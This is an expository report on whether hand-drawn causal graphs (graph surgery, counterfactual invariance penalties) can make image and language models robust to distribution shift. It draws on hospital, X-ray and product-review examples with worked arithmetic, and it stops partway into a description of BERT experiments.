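# Whether hand-specified causal graphs can make image and language models robust

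## How a causal graph protects a predictor when the variables are known

A machine-learning model that predicts a label from an input, such as a disease from a patient's record, uses whatever patterns link the two in its training data. Some of those patterns hold only where the data came from. One family of remedies uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A person draws the graph and marks the parts that are likely to differ between where the model is trained and where it is used. Mathematical rules then yield a predictor that those differences cannot harm. Statisticians and computer scientists developed these rules for tables, whose columns already represent meaningful variables such as age, dose or diagnosis. Images and text come as pixels and words instead, so it is an open question whether the approach can make image and language models more reliable.

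Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use follow a different probability distribution from its training data. It does most damage when the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the label in training, but whose link to the label changes in other settings. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) describes a model that predicted, from one hospital's records, which patients would die within three years. For 68% of the laboratory tests, the time of the order was a better predictor than the result. Ordering times depend on hospital policy and on the habits of individual doctors, so a model that relies on them can fail at another hospital.

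### Graphs, mechanisms and the parts that may change

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A clinic wants to diagnose lung cancer (Y) from records of whether a patient has chest pain (C) and takes aspirin (A). Smoking (K), which the clinic did not record, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin for heart disease. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves the pain. The causal graph therefore has four arrows: K → Y, K → A, Y → C and A → C.

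Each variable in such a graph has a mechanism, the process that generates it from its direct causes. Mathematically a mechanism is a conditional distribution. The mechanism for chest pain is P(C | Y, A), the probability of pain given the patient's cancer status and aspirin use, and the mechanism for aspirin is P(A | K), which amounts to the hospital's prescribing policy. Multiplied together, the mechanisms give the distribution of the whole table:

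P(K, Y, A, C) = P(K) · P(Y | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | Y, A)

This factorization is useful because a change in one part of the world alters only one factor. For example, prescribing policy varies between hospitals, but the way lung cancer causes pain does not. The modeller represents this in the graph by adding a selection variable (S) that points at any mechanism expected to differ between environments, here with the arrow S → A. A predictor is stable if its output does not depend on S.

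Whether it does depend on S can be read off the graph with a rule called d-separation, which tells which variables are independent, given which others. A path in the graph can pass through a variable in a few ways. In a chain, influence flows through a middle variable, and conditioning on that variable blocks it. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) takes an example from earlier work. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care more readily, so a model trained on the records learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, which is dangerous in a tool meant to decide whom to admit. If the records had included intensive-care admission, a model that conditioned on it would have blocked the path through the admission policy.

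A fork is a common cause, as when smoking leads to both cancer and aspirin use. The two effects correlate, and fixing the cause removes the correlation. A collider is a common effect, and fixing it, or anything it causes, opens a path between its causes that was closed. For example, aspirin use depends on both smoking and hospital policy, which are unrelated. Among aspirin takers they become related, because every taker smokes at a hospital that gives aspirin only to smokers, while most may not at a hospital that gives it to everyone.

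The obvious predictor fails because of that last rule. P(Y | A, C), the probability of cancer given everything on record, conditions on aspirin (A). Aspirin is a collider on the path Y ← K → A ← S, so conditioning on it connects the diagnosis to the hospital's policy. Using only pain does not help, because pain is an effect of aspirin and conditioning on it opens the same path. The standard remedy at the time, which Subbaswamy and colleagues call graph pruning, was to search for a subset of columns whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere. In this graph the only such subset is the empty one, so a pruned predictor would give every patient the same probability, the overall rate of cancer.

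### Graph surgery, with numbers

Graph surgery keeps both columns and removes the policy instead. It relies on the idea of an intervention, written do(A), which means setting a variable from outside rather than observing the value it happened to take. If a nurse handed out aspirin by coin toss, taking aspirin would carry no information about smoking, since the arrow K → A would no longer exist. Surgery asks what the probability of cancer would be in that hypothetical world, for a patient with the same aspirin use and the same pain. In the formula, the intervention deletes the factor P(A | K). What remains is

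P(K) · P(Y | K) · P(C | Y, A)

and summing over the unrecorded K turns the first two factors into the plain rate of cancer, P(Y). Hence

P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) · P(C | Y, A)

where the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer add up to one. Both factors can be estimated from the recorded columns, and neither contains the policy.

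Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of patients have lung cancer. A patient with cancer has chest pain with probability 0.8 without aspirin and 0.4 with it. For a patient without cancer, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If a patient has pain and takes aspirin, we multiply the probability of having or not having cancer by the corresponding probability of pain with aspirin. This gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for cancer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no cancer. The surgery estimate of the probability of cancer is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.5 at every hospital.

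The ordinary conditional multiplies each product by one more factor, P(A | Y), the share of patients with that diagnosis who take aspirin. Suppose 80% of cancer patients smoke and 20% of the others do. At a hospital that gives aspirin to all smokers and nobody else, these are also the shares who take aspirin, so the products become 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 and 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016, and the probability of cancer is 0.8. At a hospital that gives aspirin only to non-smokers, the two shares are reversed, and the same patient's probability of cancer is 0.2.

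The ordinary model's 0.8 is correct at the hospital where it was trained, because 80% of the aspirin-taking patients with pain there have cancer. Surgery's 0.5 is off by 0.3 at both hospitals, but the ordinary model would be off by 0.6 if it were trained where smokers get aspirin and moved to where they do not. For this patient, surgery has the lower squared error only if prescribing changes enough to bring the true probability at the new hospital below 0.65, which happens when aspirin is less than about 1.9 times as common among cancer patients as among the rest.

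The answer also depends on where the person put the marker. Suppose that hospitals differ in smoking rates as well as in prescribing. The rate of cancer then differs too, so P(Y) is no longer safe to use. Surgery therefore intervenes on the label as well, which leaves only P(C | Y, A). For the same patient, the rescaled estimate is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The estimate differs only because the modeller made a different assumption about what varies between hospitals, with the same training data. No search over subsets of columns could produce a stable predictor in this case.

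In larger graphs the deletion is not always possible, because unrecorded common causes can make an interventional distribution impossible to compute from the recorded data. The procedure of Subbaswamy and colleagues tries every set of columns to condition on, uses an existing algorithm to check whether the resulting distribution can be computed, and keeps the computable predictor that does best on held-out training data. They prove that any predictor the procedure returns is stable, and that if it returns none, no stable surgery predictor exists. They also prove that surgery solves every problem that pruning can solve and some that pruning cannot. These results apply to a hospital only if the graph describes it accurately.

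Their experiments show the same trade-off as the arithmetic. In simulated data from the aspirin graph, ordinary regression had the lowest error near the training environments, but its error grew quickly further out, while surgery's stayed flat. Surgery also did better than the pruned predictor, which could use neither column. Surgery did less well on real data, where the task was to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather in a season absent from training, using a graph that the researchers guessed. It had the lowest error in three of eight cases. Anchor regression, a method that guards only against shifts of limited size, was best or tied for best in the other five. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that surgery tends to win where ordinary regression does badly, but both methods had their highest error in the same season, 47.7 for ordinary regression and 54.8 for surgery.

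### Stating the shifts or extracting them from data

Surgery belongs to a class of methods that Subbaswamy and colleagues in 2022 call declarative. A person states which relationships may shift, and the method returns a predictor that is stable to exactly those shifts. For a chest X-ray model, one might declare shifts in scanner manufacturer, image orientation and colour encoding. One can check the guarantee against the graph. A predictor is stable if no open path from its inputs to the label runs through an unstable arrow and the mechanism of the label itself does not shift. The method requires someone who knows what is likely to change, and it does not protect against shifts that no one declared.

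Imperative methods require no such statement. They take datasets from several environments and automatically extract whatever relationship with the label holds in all of them. One prominent example, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. Many of these methods guarantee that the predictor has the smallest possible maximum error over the range of environments supplied. A developer with X-rays from many hospitals can thus expect decent results at a new hospital that resembles a mixture of the old ones. But the developer cannot find out whether the model is stable to a new scanner, because nobody knows how the training hospitals differed, or by how much.

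The 2022 paper sorts declarative predictors by how precisely they remove arrows from the graph. Conditioning on a subset of columns is the least precise method, because it often has to discard sound arrows to get rid of a bad one. Intervening on a variable deletes all the arrows into it. Counterfactuals, the values a variable would have had if one of its causes had been different, can be used to remove a single arrow and keep its neighbours. The more precise methods need stronger assumptions. A conditional distribution can always be learned from the data, an interventional one only sometimes, and a counterfactual one usually requires knowing something about the equations themselves, for instance that they are linear.

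### Causal features on real tables

These guarantees all hold only if the graph is correct and the shifts are of the kind it describes. How often real tabular data meet these conditions is an empirical question. In 2024, Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* tested a simple version of the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from distinct domains. They sorted the columns for each task by hand, consulting published research. They counted a column as causal only if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences the column. A wider set, which they called arguably causal, added columns whose influence is plausible or runs both ways. For diabetes, the causal set had four of 25 columns, including education and former smoking, and the arguably causal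 set added obesity and diet. Hypertension and heart disease counted as anti-causal because diabetes causes them.

They then trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every available column had the best accuracy, up to error bars, both inside and outside the training domain. The wider causal set likewise beat the narrow one. Causal predictors lost less accuracy in a new domain on only one task, hospital mortality, and only because the causal model predicted the majority outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal columns to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had any. IRM and its relatives, which could run on eight tasks, never improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal columns. Algorithms that try to discover the causes from data mostly returned nothing.

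Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorems, but they doubt that the assumptions hold in tables like these, and they place the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods. Their robustness checks make it unlikely that one or two misclassified columns explain their results. In the aspirin graph, the only cause of the label is smoking, which nobody recorded, so a predictor restricted to causal columns would have no inputs. But surgery can use pain, an effect of the label, because the mechanism of pain is stable. Nastl and Hardt tested whether causes make better inputs, which is a narrower question than whether a correct graph with correct markings makes a better predictor.

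Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply similarly in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots for three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the columns classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were the ones whose relation to the label shifted most between domains, while the relation hardly shifted for many non-causal columns. They argue that either the columns were misclassified or unrecorded common causes distort the relationship. To show that the theory still works when its conditions hold, they generated data in which the influence of the non-causal columns reverses sign between training and test, and the causal predictor performed better on it.

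The diagnosis seems right to me for the three tasks they examined, but it is an awkward defence. The example is synthetic, and a reversed sign is a very large shift. If careful researchers who can consult the literature still pick columns that turn out to be unstable, then drawing the graph by hand is itself a weak point in the method.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains how unrecorded common causes can make methods that look for an invariant relation fail. Food-stamp receipt depends on household circumstances, but also on eligibility rules that differ from state to state and may not appear in the table. When the distribution of a hidden common cause of the inputs and the label changes between environments, the relation between the recorded columns and the label changes too, so there is no invariant relation among them to find. In the paper's simulation,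 the label rises with the input inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM and similar methods also get the direction wrong. A column that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label can help here, because it carries information about the hidden cause.

*When Shifts Happen*, the ICLR 2026 conference slides for the same work by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, reports accuracy in new domains for each of Nastl and Hardt's three sets of columns. Boosted decision trees reached 69.9% with the causal set, 76.7% with the arguably causal set and 77.0% with all columns. A plain neural network reached 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from relaxing the strict definition of a cause. Adding the remaining columns helps little and sometimes slightly lowers accuracy.

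*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly how the size of the shift affects prediction error in a toy model of skin cancer. The label has two causes and two symptoms. Between the training population and the target population, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the mechanism of the other symptom does not change. A predictor that uses only the causes has an expected squared error of 1, and adding the stable symptom reduces it to 1/2, whatever the value of t. Using all four variables gives an error of 1/3 + t²/9. This is the lowest of the three until t reaches about 1.22, but it grows without limit and exceeds even the causes-only error once t passes about 2.45. So on a benchmark where domains differ mildly, the causal theory itself predicts the result that Nastl and Hardt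 obtained.

A practitioner rarely knows t in advance. Kostin and colleagues show that a few labelled cases from the target population are enough to choose between predictors if their errors there differ enough. The number of cases needed grows as one over that difference, plus a minimum that depends on the number of columns. They also prove that with fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit of the better predictor. The errors of the four-column predictor and the stable one differ by only 1/18 at t = 1 but by 5/6 at t = 3, so a small sample can detect the large shifts that make a causal graph useful.

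## Why the method cannot be applied directly to pixels and words

Graph surgery has three requirements. The variables it uses must be observed, so that each has its own column in the data. The mechanism that changes between environments must belong to one of those columns, because Subbaswamy and colleagues allow interventions only on observed variables. The data must also be rich enough to estimate the conditional distributions in the resulting formula. The clinic's table of aspirin and chest pain meets all three, but each is hard to meet with chest X-rays or product reviews.

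### An X-ray model that learned to recognize hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They trained an image-recognition network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

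Much of the higher figure came from the network telling the two hospital systems apart. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Another network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Training on these sets improved results on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

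The small label marking the left or right side of the body helped to identify the hospital, but so did many other regions of the image. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess what else contributed. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the cues as text, orientation and colouring, which depend on equipment, hospital policy and technicians' preferences.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, drew a causal graph for this case. Its nodes are pneumonia (Y), the X-ray (X), the style of the X-ray (Z) and the hospital department (W), which nobody recorded. The mechanism that may change is P(Z | W), each department's choice of style. The graph has the same shape as the aspirin graph, with department in place of smoking, style in place of aspirin, and the X-ray in place of chest pain. So surgery gives

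P(Y | X, do(Z)) ∝ P(Y) · P(X | Y, Z)

This would solve the problem if the hospital's files had a column for style, but they contain only pixels, and nothing in them indicates which aspects of the picture are style and which are lung. A robust network would have to learn that separation, which is already built into the graph because the X-ray and its style are two nodes. The graph in their 2022 paper still has both nodes.

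### What surgery returns when the whole image is one node

Without that separation, the only observed nodes are the image X and the label Y, and the nuisance Z is hidden. The derivation below is this report's own, based on the published algorithm.

The algorithm first removes the hidden variables from the graph, a step called latent projection. If a chain of arrows leads from one remaining variable to another through hidden variables only, projection replaces the chain with a single arrow. If two remaining variables share a hidden cause, it joins them with a double-headed arrow. In the X-ray graph, the selection variable S points at the hidden style variable Z, which influences the image X. Projection replaces S → Z → X with S → X, so S now points at the whole image. The algorithm must intervene on every variable that S points at, which here means X. It may then condition on any observed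 variables other than X and Y, but there are none. The only remaining candidate is P(Y | do(X)).

In the anticausal case, where the disease causes the image, this candidate is easy to compute. Intervening on X deletes all the arrows into it, including the one from Y. An image that someone sets from outside carries no information about the patient's lungs, so

P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y)

The predictor gives every patient the same probability, the base rate of pneumonia, so it is stable but ranks patients no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. The algorithm also intervenes on the label, which worked in the aspirin example when smoking rates differed, but here that leaves nothing to predict from. If the base rate varies between hospitals, as it did between Mount Sinai and the NIH, S also points at Y and the algorithm returns failure.

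Surgery discards the information about the lungs along with the style because a mechanism belongs to a whole node. Once S points at X, the graph allows any change in P(X | Y), including a change in what pneumonia looks like. The modeller knows that only the style varies, but a graph with a single image node cannot represent this.

The result differs in the causal case, where the input causes the label. Suppose that the text of a review (X) influences whether readers vote it helpful (Y), that its sentiment (Z) is the nuisance, and that the product type, which is unrecorded, influences both sentiment and votes. After projection, S points at X, X points at Y, and a double-headed arrow joins X and Y. The only candidate is again P(Y | do(X)). It no longer equals the base rate, because the text affects the votes, but the data do not determine it.

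In an invented example, half of all reviews are enthusiastic and half are flat, and readers vote every enthusiastic review helpful and no flat one. Suppose someone picked a review at random and rewrote it to sound enthusiastic. If enthusiasm itself wins votes, the rewritten review would get a helpful vote with probability 1. But enthusiasm might have no effect, and half the reviews might be of books, whose buyers write enthusiastically and vote generously, while other buyers do neither. Then the probability would be 1/2, the chance that the review is of a book. Both explanations produce the same data, so the algorithm returns failure. Because Subbaswamy and colleagues proved the algorithm complete, no other stable surgery predictor exists for this graph. If there were no hidden common cause, P(Y | do(X)) would equal P(Y | X), which ordinary training already estimates.

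Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) report a similar result for photographs in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*. They treat the photograph as a cause of its label, because a person looks at it before labeling it. In their graph, hidden concepts influence both, and S points to the photograph. They prove that P(Y | X) changes between environments but P(Y | do(X)) does not, and that images and labels alone are not enough to compute P(Y | do(X)).

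Mao and colleagues assume that an image splits into causal factors, such as the shape of a waterbird, and spurious ones, such as patches of blue water, and that a network's representation keeps all the causal factors. A second network receives this representation together with a different image. Its prediction must match what a labeller would say about the causal factors of the first image combined with the spurious factors of the second. Averaging the predictions over many second images then removes the influence of the original background. Compared with standard ways of using the same representations, the method gained up to 25% on bird photographs with changed backgrounds and up to 8% on sketches of everyday objects. These gains are evidence that the averaging helps, but they do not test the assumed split, which Mao and colleagues concede may not hold in all settings.

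Choosing between the two directions can be hard even for a single dataset. Pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, which suggests the anticausal graph. But the labels in Zech and colleagues' data came from written radiology reports, and a radiologist writes the report after looking at the image, which suggests the causal graph. Surgery returns the base rate under the anticausal graph and, if there is a hidden common cause, nothing under the causal one.

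Treating every pixel as a separate node does not help. Colouring affects the whole picture, so after projection S points at every pixel, and the algorithm must intervene on all of them and again has nothing left to condition on. The exception is a nuisance that always occupies the same place, such as a label printed in one corner, where surgery would amount to ignoring that corner. Pixels also make poor variables because the same position can show a rib in one patient and lung tissue in another. Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) make a related point in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*. They blacked out parts of photographs to see which network features responded, and stress that this is not an intervention on the scene itself. Erasing the pixels of a bridge does not show what would happen to the cars if the bridge were gone.

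Graphs over just an input and a label are still used for other purposes. For example, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses them to assess the average error of a given classifier in a new environment.

### Too few comparable images

Even if someone recorded the style of every X-ray, the surgery formula would still contain P(X | Y, Z), a probability distribution over entire images. For chest pain, the corresponding term had four numbers, one for each combination of diagnosis and aspirin use. An X-ray at the size Zech and colleagues used has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and modelling how they vary together is much harder than classifying the image.

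One can avoid this when the data include a column for the changeable variable. In a hospital experiment in their 2022 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the value that the changeable variable took for that patient. This has the same effect as graph surgery and requires no model of the other inputs. One can weight images the same way when training a classifier if someone has labelled the nuisance variable.

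A lack of overlap is harder to make up for. To separate the effect of a hospital from that of a disease, the data must include similar images from different hospitals. But a network could identify the hospital almost every time, so an X-ray from Mount Sinai rarely looks like one from the NIH. Any estimate of how an image from one hospital would relate to pneumonia at the other therefore relies on the network's extrapolation.

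Recent theory has not removed this requirement. The method in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) moves a learned representation from one environment to another, and its proof assumes that some real input in the second environment has that representation.

### Models that learn their own features

Subbaswamy and colleagues explicitly restrict their 2022 analysis to methods that operate directly on the observed variables. This excludes methods that learn intermediate features, including the neural networks that people normally use for images and text.

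They do suggest a way to probe such a model after training. The first step is to detect which mechanisms differ between the available environments, using algorithms that infer graphs from data. The next is to reweight the evaluation data to imitate an environment where one of those mechanisms has changed, and check whether the model's calibration, meaning the match between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, changes too.

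In their experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, they reweighted records of 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital to simulate a hundred hospitals that differ in how readily doctors order a blood test for patients with sepsis. A model trained without any protection did worse than the stable models once the link between sepsis and test orders had moved far enough from its training value. They could reweight the visits because the records include whether a doctor ordered the test. To test an X-ray model for dependence on style in the same way, someone would have to label the style of the evaluation images. That takes less work than labelling a whole training set, and it could expose a bad model before a hospital uses it. But it can detect dependence only on styles that someone thought to label, and they did not try it on images.

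For raw images and text, Subbaswamy and colleagues only cite other work that trains a network to ignore style using several views or altered copies of an image.

### Measuring a few concepts first

To apply surgery to images or text, one could train detectors for a few meaningful concepts, put their outputs in a table and draw a graph over the columns, but the table may leave out concepts that matter. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues consider this approach for product reviews in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). If topic influences helpfulness and sentiment does not influence topic, one could extract the topic and predict helpfulness from that alone. But helpfulness may also depend on writing quality, tone and other abstract properties that nobody has labelled, and they call listing all such variables "a herculean task". Even for ordinary tables, Subbaswamy and colleagues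 warn that it becomes difficult to specify a whole graph with confidence as the number of variables grows, and that one missing or reversed arrow can make a supposedly stable predictor unstable.

An incomplete list could still be useful. The measurements are a more serious problem, because a model that detects a concept in an image is itself an image classifier and can learn its own shortcuts.

Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia. At the training hospital, a detector for cloudy areas in the lung flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. The probability that a flagged patient has pneumonia is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or two thirds. At another hospital, the scanner produces paler images, and the detector flags 40% of the patients without pneumonia. The probability there is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or one third. The modeller has correctly marked the mechanism that leads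 from pneumonia to cloudy lungs as stable. But the data column contains the detector's output, not the true state of the lungs, so graph surgery predicts two thirds at both hospitals.

The modeller could correct the graph by adding an arrow from S to the detector's column. But if all the concepts come from a network that responds to style, S needs an arrow to every column, and surgery can again predict only the base rate. Surgery can correct for the detector's errors if they depend only on a style that someone recorded and that the training data include, just as it handled the effect of aspirin on pain. It cannot correct for a style that nobody recorded or that first appears after deployment.

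Sites can measure the same variable differently even before anyone trains a detector. In Zech and colleagues' data, a proprietary program with handcrafted rules extracted the NIH's labels from radiology reports. For Mount Sinai, the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a simple text model to label the rest. Curators labelled the Indiana X-rays manually. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between the sites may therefore come from the labelling methods.

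Lopez-Paz and colleagues tried to recover causal relations from measured concepts. They used a network to score a large collection of photographs for 20 kinds of object, then applied an algorithm that guesses which of two variables causes the other. On a standard test with real pairs of variables, the algorithm was right 79% of the time. They note that the scores only stand in for the objects in the scene and do not cause one another, since the network computes them all from the same pixels. In a preliminary test on pairs of objects, the strongest relations included "bus causes car" and "television causes chair". The photographs may well contain such regularities, but a person drawing a causal graph of street scenes and living rooms would probably not include either arrow.

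## Coarse graphs that name only the label and one nuisance

Veitch and colleagues' method is for cases where a modeller cannot list everything that should affect a prediction but is sure that one attribute should not, such as a product review's sentiment when predicting its helpfulness. Their causal graph contains the label (Y), this nuisance attribute (Z) and the input (X), which they divide into parts according to how each part relates to Y and Z. The modeller does not have to say what the parts mean or find them in the text. The modeller uses the graph only to derive a statistical pattern that a good model's predictions must show, then trains an ordinary network with a penalty for departing from that pattern.

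### Counterfactual invariance

The method formalizes a common test for language models, in which a tester changes a detail that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes too. For example, a sentiment model should give the same answer after "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Let X(z) stand for the text that would have existed if the nuisance had taken the value z and everything else had been the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

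f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, with exceptions only in cases that have probability zero. Nobody can check this directly in ordinary data, because the data contain only one version of each review.

A nuisance can predict the label well even when changing the nuisance would not change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of reviews that tend to be positive about pizza and negative about sushi. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a favourable review would leave it favourable, but a model trained on such reviews becomes more accurate by relying on which food is mentioned.

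Veitch and colleagues split the input into three parts. The Z-free part is whatever the nuisance Z does not influence, which might include a review's topic if the nuisance is sentiment. The Y-free part has no causal link to the label Y, like enthusiastic phrases that earn a review no helpfulness votes. The shared part has links to both. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write at greater length and in more detail, which makes the review more helpful. They prove that if Z is discrete, the Z-free part is well defined, and that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on that part.

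In the causal graph, the text influences the label, as when readers vote on a review after reading it. Its arrows are Z-free part → Y, Z → shared part → Y, and Z → Y-free part. In the anticausal graph, the label influences the text, as when a film critic's star rating shapes the review and the film's genre is the nuisance. Its arrows are Y → Z-free part, Y → shared part ← Z, and Z → Y-free part.

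Both graphs also allow a non-causal link between Y and Z. It can come from a hidden common cause, as when book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. It can also come from sample selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then horror will be associated with high ratings in the dataset. An ordinary model uses such a link to predict Y, with the Y-free part as a stand-in for Z.

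### What an invariant predictor must satisfy

An invariant predictor depends only on the Z-free part of the input, so any independence between that part and Z must also hold between the predictions and Z. The rules of d-separation show which independences the graph implies.

In the anticausal graph, every path from Z to the Z-free part goes through Y and leaves Y along the arrow Y → Z-free part. Conditioning on Y blocks all of these paths, whether Y and Z are linked by a common cause, by selection or by both. An invariant model's predictions must therefore be independent of Z given Y. Among films with the same rating, the predictions must have the same distribution for every genre.

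In the causal graph the arrow points the other way, so Y is a common effect. A path from Z through the shared part or a hidden common cause meets the arrow from the Z-free part at Y, and it is closed unless we condition on Y. Without selection, the predictions must therefore be independent of Z without any conditioning, and conditioning on Y would create a dependence.

In an invented example, half of all reviews are well written, and writing quality is independent of product type. A review gets a helpful vote with probability 0.2, plus 0.4 if it is well written, plus 0.4 if it is about a book. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative. A predictor that uses only writing quality gives the same mix of predictions for positive and negative reviews. But among the reviews that readers voted helpful, 62.5% of the positive ones and 75% of the negative ones are well written. A penalty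 on the dependence between predictions and sentiment given Y would therefore push the network away from this predictor, even though it ignores sentiment.

Selection changes the answer in the causal graph, because the data then include only cases that passed a filter on Y and Z. The filter is a common effect of the two, so this restriction opens a path from Z through Y to the Z-free part. Conditioning on Y closes that path but opens any path on which Y is a common effect, so the conditional independence follows only if no such paths exist. Veitch and colleagues therefore require that Y and Z have no hidden common cause and that their association is purely spurious, meaning that once the Z-free part and Z are known, the rest of the text carries no further information about Y.

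| Direction | Source of the link between Y and Z | Predictions must be | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Common cause, selection or both | Independent of Z given Y | Conditional |
| Text causes label | Common cause only | Independent of Z | Marginal |
| Text causes label | Selection only, and purely spurious | Independent of Z given Y | Conditional |
| Text causes label | Common cause and selection | Neither condition follows | None |

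When Z is a person's sex or race, fairness researchers call a prediction's independence of Z demographic parity, its independence of Z given Y equalized odds, and its counterfactual invariance to Z counterfactual fairness. On this analysis, counterfactual fairness implies one of the other two, depending on how the data were generated.

### Turning the conditions into training penalties

To train a network towards independence, one needs a number that measures how far apart two distributions of predictions are. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score that equals 1 when a and b are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let a and a′ be two independent draws from distribution P, and let b and b′ be two independent draws from Q. Then

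MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)]

where E denotes the average. The formula compares the similarity of draws within each distribution with the similarity of draws across the two. With the Gaussian kernel that they chose, the result is zero only if P and Q are identical.

For a label and a nuisance with two values each, the marginal penalty is

MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1) )

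and the conditional penalty is

MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=0), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=0) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=1), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=1) )

The training objective is the usual prediction error plus one of these penalties, weighted by λ. Training estimates the penalty separately on each batch. The method needs data from only one environment, but every training example needs a value of Z.

Using the wrong penalty can lower accuracy. Suppose the label causes the text, the two values of Z are equally common, and the label is 1 in 70% of cases with Z=0 and 30% of cases with Z=1. A perfect classifier satisfies conditional independence, because its predictions equal the label. It violates marginal independence, because it predicts 1 for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. Any classifier that predicts 1 equally often in both groups has an accuracy of at most 80%.

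### The guarantee in new domains

Veitch and colleagues connect invariance to distribution shift by limiting how domains may differ. Two domains are causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same label distribution P(Y), and differ only in the distribution of the hidden common cause or in the selection rule. The invariant predictor with the lowest error in the training domain also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor in a compatible domain. This holds for squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

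In the anticausal graph the proof is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(Y | Z-free part) ∝ P(Y) · P(Z-free part | Y)

The definition of compatibility fixes the first factor, and the graph implies that the second is the same in all compatible domains. As in graph surgery, the predictor consists of factors that do not change. The requirement on P(Y) is substantial. Pneumonia rates differ greatly between hospitals in Zech and colleagues' data, which would violate it, so a predictor trained at one hospital would need its base rate corrected before use at the other.

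In the causal graph with selection alone, the guarantee again requires a purely spurious association. With a hidden common cause U instead, it also requires the Z-free part and U to affect the label additively:

Y = g(Z-free part) + h(U) + noise

If well-written reviews got more votes for clothing but not for books, the relation between writing and votes would depend on the share of books in each domain. A predictor trained in one domain would then be wrong in another, even if it ignored sentiment.

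The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other, and another predictor may be better in every domain. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the input is 1 when the label Y and the nuisance Z are both 1, and 0 otherwise. When the input is 1, the label must be 1. But changing Z can change the input, so an invariant predictor must give the same answer for both inputs. If Y and Z are independent fair coins, that answer is right half the time, while predicting that the label equals the input is right three quarters of the time.

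They prove that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error over all compatible domains if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. Choosing a nuisance therefore requires judging that the information it carries is not worth keeping. The theorem also assumes exact invariance, which the penalties do not guarantee.

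### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on each task with one of the two penalties and λ between 0 and 128. The first experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They added a nuisance by attaching a suffix to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when Z was 1 and "theyyyyy" when Z was 0. The label was whether the review had four or five stars, and it matched Z in 30% of the training reviews. This is an anticausal task, because the reviewer writes the text to explain the score.

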